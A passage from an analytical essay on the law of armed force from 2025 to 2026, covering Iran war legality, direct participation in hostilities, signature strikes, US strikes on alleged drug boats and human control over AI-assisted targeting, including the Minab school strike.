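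Shany and Cohen compare this attitude with the argument that NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was illegal but legitimate. They think many governments excused the attack because Iran had killed thousands of protesters and the Security Council had failed to contain it. They also warn against reading diplomatic statements as careful legal analysis, since some states that condemned this attack had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton reply in *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026) that the attack clearly violated the Charter.

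On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, demanding that Iran stop attacking Bahrain and other states in the region. The resolution had 135 co-sponsors, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Condemning Iranian Attacks on Gulf States* (2026). Russia and China abstained, angry that the text ignored the American and Israeli strikes, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026) reports that a Russian draft on the wider crisis failed the same day.

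The resolution's co-sponsors were condemning Iran's attacks on its neighbours, so their support does not show broad acceptance of the American position. Because those attacks had already happened, the Gulf states' own claim of self-defence was consistent with even the narrowest reading of Article 51. Given the number of co-sponsors, at least sixty must belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which opposes any reinterpretation of that article. These states could support the resolution without changing their position.

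Britain's later conduct is harder to classify. It insisted that it was "not at war" but allowed American forces to use joint bases for strikes on Iran, and PBS reports that Britain cited Iran's "scorched-earth strategy". By then Iran was attacking states across the region, so Britain could allow this without accepting the original American justification.

Hamilton points out that Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia had voted in the same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion. These governments still treated the ban on force as binding law when an adversary broke it. Their restraint over Iran is better evidence of how much they depended on the United States than of a change in how they read Article 51.

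## How the category of people who may be attacked grew

A state must choose lawful targets however widely it reads the right of self-defence. In a war with an armed group, the only people it may attack are the group's fighters and any civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. American drone strikes raised the question of how much a state must know about someone before treating him as a fighter. American lawyers had separately widened the list of objects that armed forces may destroy. The United States drew on both developments when it began killing people on alleged drug boats in September 2025.

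### What counts as a direct part

Two 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The United States has joined neither protocol but accepts that this rule generally reflects customary law. Neither text defines a direct part. Between 2003 and 2008 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, held five meetings with 40 to 50 legal experts to work out a definition. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, set out the organisation's own conclusions, which bind no state. Under the guidance, a civilian's act counts only if it passes three tests:

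1. Threshold of harm: the act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects. Tapping the high command's telephones is enough, but refusing to act as an informant is not.
2. Direct causation: the act must cause that harm in one step, or form an integral part of a specific operation that does. Planting a roadside bomb passes, while assembling it in a workshop generally fails.
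3. Link to the conflict, which lawyers call belligerent nexus: the act must be designed to help one side by harming the other. Refugees who happen to block a road fail this test, and civilians who block it to help insurgents escape pass.

Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose protection only while they do so, including during preparation and the journey there and back. A farmer who fires mortars at night is a protected civilian in his field the next day. Members of an organised armed group are not civilians if they have what Melzer calls a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. An enemy may attack them at any time until they give up that role. The group's recruiters, trainers, financiers, propagandists and smugglers remain civilians unless they also fight, plan or command. An attacker who is in doubt about someone must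 presume that he is protected.

These categories are narrow. The bomb-maker from the earlier example once built a bomb that killed four diplomats and now trains recruits. Even if his group were at war with the United States, he would remain a civilian under the guidance unless he also helped to plan, command or carry out attacks, because bomb-making in a workshop and general training are both indirect participation.

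About a dozen of the experts thought parts of the guidance were wrong and withdrew from the project, according to Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, co-written by one of them. They agreed that a causal link was necessary but rejected the one-step requirement. They considered makers of improvised bombs and voluntary human shields to be taking a direct part in hostilities. The guidance also treats the two sides of a civil war unequally, because rebels may attack an army's cook, who is a soldier, but the army may not attack a civilian who cooks for the rebels.

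### The ammunition truck

The experts did agree that a civilian who drives an ammunition truck to a gun battery firing at the front passes all three tests. The crew will use the shells almost at once, so the delivery is part of the fighting, and the enemy may aim at the driver on the way there and back.

Suppose a civilian driver takes shells from a factory to a port, where a ship will carry them to a storehouse in the war zone. He is helping one side, and the shells may kill someone. But other people have to ship, store, distribute and fire them first, so his driving fails the causation test for direct participation in hostilities, and he keeps his protection from attack. His truck is still a military objective, and an air force may bomb it if his probable death would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The air force must also take feasible precautions to spare him, which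 could mean waiting until he has parked and walked away.

In a third version, someone has hidden a remote-controlled bomb in the truck without the driver's knowledge. The operation is plainly hostile, but Melzer would still treat the driver as protected from attack because he isn't knowingly taking part.

### Strikes on unidentified people

These rules assume that an attacker knows what a person is doing. In a signature strike, the attacker does not know who the target is and relies only on a pattern of behaviour. "Personality" strikes, by contrast, target known individuals (UCLA International Institute, 2013). Heller (2013) wrote in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* that the vast majority of American drone attacks had been signature strikes.

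Drones killed about 500 "militants" between 2008 and 2010, of whom only 8 per cent, or some 40 people, were top or mid-level figures, according to a Reuters figure cited in the abstract of Heller's article (Opinio Juris, *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, 2012). The other 460 could still have been lawful targets, since an ordinary fighter is as lawful a target as his commander. But the government probably knew far less about them than about the leaders, so the lawfulness of their deaths depended on how accurately it had interpreted their behaviour.

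Crews could often observe that behaviour for a long time. Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012) describes strikes that followed a sustained "pattern of life", which analysts pieced together from continuous video and software that traced people's movements and contacts. Barack Obama let the practice continue in Pakistan and authorised it in Yemen in April 2012.

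Attackers can lawfully infer from a person's behaviour that he belongs to an armed group. Such groups seldom issue identity cards, and Melzer accepts "conclusive behaviour" as evidence, such as repeatedly taking part in attacks. But a pattern of travel and meetings may show only that a man lives among fighters. Melzer also warns that attackers cannot reliably tell whether a civilian who is not fighting now has fought persistently before and intends to do so again.

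Heller sorted 14 signatures by whether they could justify an attack. The think tank CNAS (2013) quotes an account in which he considered two of them legally justified: unknown people transporting weapons, and known al-Qaeda compounds. The table compares these two with three looser signatures and applies the Red Cross tests to those three.

| Signature | May the attacker strike? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
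| Transporting weapons | Yes, according to Heller | It can be part of an attack |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Yes, according to Heller | The place itself indicates a military role, though any civilians inside still count |
| "Facilitating" terrorism | Depends on the act | Guiding fighters to an ambush is direct participation, but lending them money is not |
| Meeting known militants | Not on this evidence alone | The person may be a relative, a trader or a local elder |
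| Being a man of fighting age where militants operate | No | It is neither an act nor a role |

The ammunition truck example suggests that Heller's first category is too broad as stated. Someone who moves rifles between two storehouses is transporting weapons, but under the guidance he is not a direct participant, and neither is the driver on the way to the port. Where many men carry guns, a drone crew may not be able to tell a delivery to fighters from an ordinary journey.

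The United States also reportedly made it easier to classify people killed in strikes as combatants. In May 2012 the *New York Times*, citing several administration officials, reported that the government in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence proved them innocent. A year later the administration denied that it treated every such man near a target as a combatant. If the report was accurate, the government reversed the presumption of civilian status when it counted the dead.

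The method used to count the dead can affect later targeting decisions, even though it does not authorise any attack. In *The Right to Life and the International Law Framework*, Heyns, Akande and colleagues cite independent estimates that American drones killed at least 2,300 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2014, including 420 identified civilians, about 150 of them children. Under the reported method, the official count of civilian deaths would leave out civilian men unless someone produced evidence that they were civilians. Officials who relied on that count would believe their targeting criteria were more accurate than they were, and would have less reason to tighten them.

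These practices mainly affected working standards, under which "militant" could come to mean a man nobody had shown to be a civilian. They did not give other states a new legal definition to accept or reject. The United States kept its criteria largely secret and denied the most controversial account of how it counted casualties.

### Objects that pay for a war

The law is less strict about objects than about people. An army may attack an object that makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Everyone agrees that these objects can include equipment used in the fighting and factories that supply it. The United States adds "war-sustaining" objects, mostly things that earn money to pay for the war. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives the example of Union troops destroying Confederate cotton in the American Civil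 War. The doctrine has little to do with drones and was already in Air Force and Navy manuals in the 1980s.

During the war in Afghanistan, NATO officials disagreed over whether troops could attack the drug trade, from which the Taliban profited. According to Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear*, the alliance's American supreme commander and the US defence secretary argued that troops could attack drug producers and traffickers, as well as drug assets that funded the insurgency. A German general in the chain of command and the American commander in Afghanistan replied that this would be unlawful. Their view prevailed, and in 2008 NATO agreed to support Afghan law enforcement by destroying drug assets linked to the insurgency. The Pentagon's manual nevertheless cites the destruction of narcotics in Afghanistan as an example of attacking what sustains a war.

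The United States later bombed refineries and tanker trucks that earned money for Islamic State. In 2016 Jennifer O'Connor, the Pentagon's general counsel, said the oil qualified as a military target because it was the group's main source of support, the proceeds went directly to its fighters, and the group could not easily replace the income. She added that each further link between an object and the fighting makes the military advantage of attacking it less certain. On this reasoning, a business that gives an armed group a small share of its profits would probably not qualify.

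American forces treated the tanker drivers as civilians. Before attacking, aircraft dropped leaflets urging the drivers to leave their trucks at once. If the Pentagon had believed that driving a tanker was direct participation, it would have had no legal duty to warn them. Like the man taking shells to the port, the drivers were not themselves targets, though their trucks were.

Even for objects, most states reject the American view, as a manual published by the US Naval War College acknowledges. Nearly all the expert groups that wrote manuals on naval, air, cyber and space warfare rejected it too. A study group of the International Law Association objected that an enemy could say that almost any civilian activity indirectly sustains a war. Supporters can answer that oil money buys rifles, and that O'Connor's conditions exclude most of the economy. Without those conditions, a farm that exports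 grain could be a target.

### From the tanker to its driver

On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, had approved the operation in a memorandum dated 23 December 2025. Lawfare's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture Attacks on Venezuela* describes the heavily redacted version that the department released on 13 January. The office argued that the president has inherent power to order the arrest of fugitives abroad and that the operation would not amount to war in the constitutional sense.

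Referring to strikes on drug boats, the office wrote that the law of armed conflict allows the killing of civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and it gave "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as an example of doing so. It cited no authority for this. The example has implications well beyond Venezuela because it extends a disputed category of objects to the people who work with them. If the office is right, the leaflets over the oil tankers were unnecessary, because the people working with the tankers could lawfully have been attacked.

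| Civilian | Red Cross guidance | Pentagon manual | Memorandum, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives shells to a gun at the front | May be attacked | May be attacked | May be attacked |
| Works in an arms factory far from the fighting | Protected | Protected | Probably may be attacked |
| Drives an oil tanker that funds an armed group | Protected | Protected | May be attacked |
| Grows crops whose export pays for the war | Protected | Protected | May be attacked |

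Two law-of-war specialists writing in Just Security regard the memorandum's claim as simply wrong. Every expert in the Red Cross project, including those who withdrew, agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection. It would make no sense to protect people who make ammunition but allow attacks on people who only help pay for it. The Pentagon's manual sets a looser test than the guidance, based partly on how much an act contributes to the war, but even under that test, citizens' general contributions to the war effort don't make them lawful targets.

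They also point out that the claim would endanger Americans. The US military depends heavily on civilian contractors, and an enemy that adopted the memorandum's wording could claim a right to kill many of them. They urge the administration to say whether the sentence was a deliberate change of position and to correct it if it was not.

They found no earlier case of the US government publicly taking so broad a view. But in the NATO dispute over Afghanistan, the American defence secretary had already argued for attacking traffickers as well as their drugs. Allies and an American general stopped the idea that time.

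The sentence is weak evidence of customary law. It may be careless drafting, it appears in a document about something else, and the Pentagon's manual and its treatment of the tanker drivers contradict it. The sentence may matter more inside the US government, because a February 2025 executive order made the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on all executive branch employees in their official work, so a military lawyer who prefers the manual's position may find it hard to say so.

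### The strikes on alleged drug boats

On 2 September 2025 the United States killed 11 people on a boat in the southern Caribbean. Two of them survived the first strike and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. Even in a war, an attacker must spare enemies who are shipwrecked and have stopped fighting.

*Killing Spree* (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), a report for the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), a human rights group, counts 63 attacks and 221 deaths by mid-July 2026. By 30 November, WOLA's running count (2025) had reached 70 attacks and 249 deaths. The dead include 23 people who survived a strike but whom nobody rescued. Rescuers had recovered only three survivors. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of at least 248 deaths, even after another strike on 5 December.

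The Justice Department's opinion on the boats remains secret. Isacson and Walsh date it to 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. The main argument is nevertheless clear from official statements and from notices to Congress, which *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report on the campaign, examines. It goes roughly as follows:

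1. The cartels are terrorist organisations. (The US list of foreign terrorist groups in the Americas grew from 4 to 24 under the second Trump administration.)
2. Their drug trafficking is an armed attack on the United States, which may defend itself.
3. The cartels are organised armed groups, and the United States is in an armed conflict with them.
4. The people on the boats are "unlawful combatants", so the military may kill them without trying to arrest them.

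Each step has serious problems. Putting a group on a terrorism list does not create a right under international law to use force against it. An armed attack requires the use of force, and smuggling cocaine is not a use of force, however many people the drug kills. An armed conflict requires organised groups and fighting of some intensity, but according to the Just Security article on the campaign, only the United States has used military force. US intelligence described Tren de Aragua, the Venezuelan gang that the first strike targeted, as a loose collection of local cells.

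The fourth step would fail even if there were a war. A crew carrying cocaine to unknown buyers is further from any fighting than the man who drives shells to a port. The war-sustaining doctrine does not justify attacking the crew either, because the gangs are not fighting a war against the United States that drug money could sustain. One of that article's writers accepts the doctrine but still rejects its use here. Without an armed conflict, human rights law would require an imminent threat to life, and nobody has shown that the boats posed one.

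The strikes also require little evidence. Pentagon officials told members of Congress that they needed to show only a connection to a designated group, even one "as much as three hops away from a known member". A hop is a link between two people. If everyone has 50 contacts, up to 125,000 people are three hops from a single gang member. Contacts overlap, so the real number would be lower, but it would still include many people who have never met a trafficker. Isacson and Walsh write that defence officials reportedly do not know the names of many of the people they kill. In that respect these are signature strikes, and the signature may be little more than a type of boat on a certain route.

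The government's argument to Congress is hard to reconcile with its claim to be at war. A 1973 law limits "hostilities" without congressional approval to 60 days, and as that deadline approached, the administration said the strikes did not amount to hostilities. It is hard to explain how someone on a boat can take a direct part in hostilities that the government says are not happening, even though the word can mean different things in an American statute and in the law of war. In March 2026 the United States also handed a survivor to the Costa Rican authorities, which is unusual treatment for a captured enemy fighter.

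### Protest, support and fading attention

Foreign governments have criticised these strikes more directly than the American targeted killings that Schweiger studied. The French foreign minister said the operations "violate international law", and the European Union's foreign policy chief said they had no legal justification. Colombia's president called them murder, Venezuela called them extrajudicial killings, and China and Mexico also objected. Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands took steps to avoid sharing intelligence that might lead to a lethal strike. A government's objection is more credible when it restricts cooperation with an ally, because the restriction also hurts its own interests.

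El Salvador, the Dominican Republic and Trinidad and Tobago appear to have provided logistical support for the strikes, and several Latin American governments applauded the campaign. Elections or other changes of government have since replaced some of the critics with leaders who are uncritical or supportive. This may make the strikes easier to continue, but a government can applaud the killing of suspected smugglers without accepting the legal theory of an armed conflict with cartels. The early protests also came from states whose people and waters the strikes affect, and a new customary rule could hardly have formed against their opposition.

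Isacson and Walsh write that after nearly 11 months each new video of a strike "barely" registered in the news. The attacks looked much alike, and newer crises displaced the story. They argue that the killings were becoming normalized. Their account is plausible, but they do not measure news coverage. The campaign also slowed after their report. WOLA recorded 11 attacks in October 2025 but only seven between August and November 2026, so there was less to cover.

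A newspaper's loss of interest in the strikes has no legal effect. France's objection stands even if France doesn't repeat it after every strike, and Colombian journalists cannot consent on behalf of Colombia. But the loss of interest may matter politically. A government that expects no public reaction to the seventieth strike has less reason to justify it, and its critics have to persuade people that the strikes are still wrong after they have become familiar.

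### Inheritance or break

The administration presents the campaign as a continuation of the war on terror. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the cartels "the 'Al Qaeda' of our hemisphere" and promised to map their networks and hunt down their members. The campaign also resembles the war on terror in practice. After 2001 the United States claimed to be at war with a scattered group far from any battlefield, attacked people it could not name, and kept much of its legal reasoning secret. In a letter to Congress after the first boat strike, Donald Trump also echoed the "unwilling or unable" argument, although these boats were at sea rather than on another state's territory.

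According to the case report, the war on terror was the model for the boat strikes, but the strikes go well beyond even the broadest earlier readings of the law. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people in an armed attack, and Congress had authorised force against those responsible, but neither is true of the cartels. Isacson and Walsh write that for more than 23 years after September 2001, administrations of both parties distinguished criminals who want profit from terrorists with political aims. Obama's lawyers also required that capture be infeasible, whereas the Coast Guard had been capturing drug crews in these waters for decades. Two retired officers quoted by Isacson and Walsh say that more than 1,000 vessels were stopped without deliberate loss of life.

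The evidence supports a limited version of the inheritance claim. Earlier practice gave officials terms and a way of organising lethal strikes, but not the facts that this legal argument needs. Drone technology explains little, since the military appears to have used crewed gunships as well. No one can show that the strikes depended on the earlier campaigns. Marco Rubio gave a practical reason for them, saying that seizing boats had not stopped the traffickers and that blowing up the boats would.

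The Coast Guard still stops suspected drug boats and arrests their crews while the military destroys other boats in the same waters. In 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general asked Southern Command, the military headquarters for the region, how it decides which boats to board and which to destroy. The command replied that it could not provide a description of the process for public release.

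## How AI-assisted targeting is redefining human control while treaty talks stall

American officials have kept secret how they choose which drug boats to destroy, but they were more open about how they chose targets in the war on Iran. In March 2026 they said that AI software had cut some targeting work from days or hours to seconds, and that people still made every final decision. How much control those people had depends on what they could know and do in the time available, as it did for the air defence crews.

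The software these officials described is an AI decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets for people who formally decide. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The treaty talks that ran into trouble in Geneva in November 2026 concern autonomous weapons, although armed forces use decision-support systems much more openly.

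### From data to a strike

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to sort through drone footage from the Middle East. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, covers most of the work between noticing an object and attacking it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) relays a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which the Pentagon later barred in a dispute over the limits on its use.

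An officer might ask Maven for missile batteries. The system returns a ranked list, and when the officer picks an entry, it suggests a unit and a weapon to attack it with. The law requires human judgment at several points along the way:

| Stage | What the software does | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Data in | Combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted messages on one map | Whether the information is current and reliable |
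| Ranked targets out | Lists possible targets by type and importance | Distinction: whether each one is a lawful target |
| Plan of attack | Suggests a unit, a weapon and a direction, and may estimate harm to civilians | Proportionality and precautions |
| Approval | Shows the options on a screen | Whether to attack, wait or cancel |
| After the attack | Reads damage reports and produces a new list | Whether the results show a mistake |

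Proportionality here means expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check that a target is military.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that no single program takes in raw data and produces an approved target. Separate tools do separate tasks, and some are much more automated than others. But Stanley said Maven had replaced "eight or nine systems" with one. Combining systems saves time, but it may also remove chances for a second team to check the same target and notice an error.

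The legal rules set no minimum time for a decision, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that they presuppose a person with enough training, information and time to judge. It also argues that an armed force can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping a precaution if it created the time pressure by choosing a faster method. On this view, an air force can't avoid a legally required ten-minute check by giving each officer only one minute.

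In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey add that better technology can raise the legal standard. If software lets an armed force check a building against recent images in seconds, that check has become feasible, and an attacker who skips it is harder to excuse.

### How long a reviewer would have

The United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The military has not published how many people reviewed them, but simple arithmetic shows what different numbers would mean. Assume that:

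- there are exactly 1,000 targets, and each needs one review during those 24 hours
- the reviewers share the targets equally, do nothing else and take no breaks
- the number of reviewers means people on duty at any moment, so an armed force working 12-hour shifts needs twice as many
- the reviewers approve everything they see, so they spend no time on targets that nobody attacks.

A day has 1,440 minutes, so one reviewer could spend 1.44 minutes on each target, and ten reviewers could spend 14.4 minutes. The next column of the table covers the case where two people check every target independently. The last column covers one check per target, assuming that planners had properly vetted 700 of the targets before the war.

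| Reviewers on duty | One check of all 1,000 | Two checks of all 1,000 | One check of 300 new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 43 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| 5 | 7.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes | 4 hours |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 72 minutes | 8 hours |

If reviewers rejected half of the software's proposals, they would have to look at 2,000 targets to approve 1,000, which would halve every time in the table. They would also have less time for moving targets, because a missile launcher may drive away before a reviewer has used the full 14 minutes.

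People may have been able to check the targets even at 1,000 a day, because the United States had prepared for the war and could have vetted fixed sites months earlier. The pace also fell. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day, which would give ten reviewers 42 minutes for each.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm had far less capacity. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, had cut its team of these specialists from ten people to one and restored only a handful of positions for the war. In a 12-hour day, one person could have spent 43 seconds on each of 1,000 targets, while the original team could have spent about seven minutes on each.

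Review time is a useful measure of human control only when considered together with what the screen shows and how freely the reviewer can say no. If the screen shows that an image is seven years old, a reviewer needs only a few seconds to ask for a newer one, but more time would not help a reviewer who can't tell that the image is old.

### Gaza and Iran

Most of what is publicly known about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from journalists. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had named tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often only to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system made mistakes. One officer described the job as a rubber stamp. The Israeli army's official position is that its information systems are "merely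 tools for analysts", as quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

Lavender's list reportedly held 37,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the work would take more than 12,000 hours. If the press account is accurate, the 20-second review made a list of that size usable. However, the account relies on intelligence officers' descriptions and does not show how long reviews took in every unit.

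Lavender also resembles the signature strikes of the drone campaigns, because it infers from data that someone belongs to an armed group. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that AI systems widen the range of people and objects that armed forces treat as lawful targets, partly by flagging patterns of behaviour as suspicious. A drone crew could follow only a few people at a time, while software can make the same kind of inference about a whole population.

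Official statements about the Iran war are more detailed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March 2026 that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He did not name the tools, but journalists reported that they included Maven and Claude.

The number 1,000 appears in several accounts of the war but refers to different things. RUSI cites claims that the United States struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that a former director of the agency that runs Maven said the system could make 1,000 recommendations in an hour. At that rate it would produce 24,000 a day, far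 more than anyone attacked, so the software's speed is poor evidence of how quickly people approved strikes.

In both wars, the claim that people approved strikes too quickly to exercise judgment is an inference. It is stronger for Gaza, where officers described their own reviews, than for Iran, where outsiders know the number of targets but not the number of reviewers. Even the American military may be unable to settle the matter. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes. Without records of AI use, neither critics nor officials can show whether it caused particular deaths or prevented any.

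### The school at Minab

An Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports this finding and notes that there has been no final accounting of the strike. Minab's prosecutor put the death toll at 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and early press reports said at least 175. Bloomberg counted 123 dead children.

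The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Defense One (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a program with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its record, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited by The Decoder. The images they used were reportedly seven years old.

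Accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In May, Klare still called AI's role unclear. In September, Bloomberg published officials' accounts of a Pentagon inquiry. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the officials blamed outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, too little time and heavy reliance on AI systems.

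These accounts can all be true. The wrong record was a human failure that predated the war, and it could have misled officers working entirely by hand. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. But software that quickly turns an old record into a ranked target gives people less time to find the error, and may make the record look recently checked.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg article, would support this explanation. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. If this account is right, each side relied on the other for the same check. Palantir later added a function that re-examines the intelligence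 behind a target.

It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or took it from an existing list, how long the last reviewer spent on it, or whether that person saw a recent image. Nobody has said publicly whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that checks the intelligence behind a target. The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. For several months officials described it as nearly complete, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

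Lawyers also disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It called the school "clearly identifiable". *AI, international law, and the Minab test* (Perez, 2026) had argued earlier that the strike broke the duty to take precautions but was not a war crime, because the attackers probably didn't intend to hit a school and international criminal law does not punish this kind of negligence.

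Perez thinks this could change as mistakes accumulate. An officer who keeps using a system known to be faulty may find it harder to call the next error reasonable, and a court might eventually infer a form of indirect intent. Perez also faults Iran for leaving a school beside a military base. Neither point relieves the United States of responsibility as a state for an unlawful strike, nor does the use of AI.

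### Is quick approval becoming the standard?

Critics such as Human Rights Watch fear that the standard of civilian protection is gradually falling. Officials promise that a person will always decide, but that person may spend only a few seconds confirming a target. Shoker and Dorsey write that systems used in this way "only nominally preserve human control". Bode and Watts found human control weakening in the same way in air defence.

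There is good evidence that AI-assisted targeting is spreading. Ukraine and Russia both use AI to process data and select targets, NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and in the same year the British army tested a system meant to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. It is less clear whether these armed forces consider a very short review acceptable, or would ask an officer to justify a longer one. Commanders praise speed, and Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks", but no government has said that 20 seconds of review is enough.

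Under the International Law Commission's tests, quick target approvals in Gaza or Iran do little to change the legal meaning of "feasible precautions", because governments keep their review times secret and officials who speak about human control assert a demanding standard. The approvals may still change what officers learn to see as a normal check.

Defenders of these systems reply that existing law covers them and that the systems can make attacks more precise. Perez agrees on the legal point, because although no rule specifically addresses AI in targeting, the general rules apply whatever method an attacker uses. People also make terrible mistakes when software plays little part. Lawfare compares Minab with an American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and a strike in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

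Software could have caught the mistake at Minab. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that automatically comparing entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to examine. The Pentagon has also developed a layer of information about civilians for Maven. In an army exercise, an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this result, and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

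The claim of greater precision lacks public evidence of this kind from actual combat. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. That total is hard to reconcile with some promises made about AI targeting, but it does not show how many people the same campaign would have killed without AI. A faster system might make each strike more accurate and still kill more civilians, because it allows many more strikes. If one attack in 100 kills civilians by mistake, 300 attacks produce three such mistakes, while 1,000 attacks at half that error rate produce five.

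The dispute is therefore mostly about whether armed forces comply with the law, since both sides accept that it applies. Records of how often reviewers rejected proposed targets and how often approved targets turned out to be civilian would help to settle it, as would a comparison of similar strikes with and without AI. If reviewers rejected many proposals for good reasons, the claim that they approved targets without scrutiny would be much weaker.

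### What the Pentagon's own directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version was still in force when the Iran war began. The directive holds both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but does not define that standard.

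The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them or require a person to approve every target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Some defensive systems that people supervise are exempt from review. Defense One reported in March 2026 that Pentagon policy still required people to select all targets, which is stricter than the directive's wording. Because the directive is a departmental policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress.

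The directive barely addresses systems such as Maven. If an officer approves each target, the weapon that strikes it is not autonomous, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on the decision. It regulates the design and approval of weapons much more closely than the pace of the work leading to an attack.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has brought autonomy into ordinary combat, mainly because both sides jam the radio links that pilots need. Often, a pilot chooses a target and software keeps the drone on course for the last stretch, even if the link fails. The pilot may then be unable to call off the attack. People have much less control over a drone that searches an area and chooses its own target.

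Russia and Ukraine both reportedly have weapons that can do more than attack a target chosen by a pilot. Human Rights Watch lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Zala Lancet among autonomous weapons that use AI for critical functions. *Forbes* reported in October 2023 that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking Russian forces without human oversight. Such reports do not establish how often drones attack this way, and observers can rarely tell from video of an explosion whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

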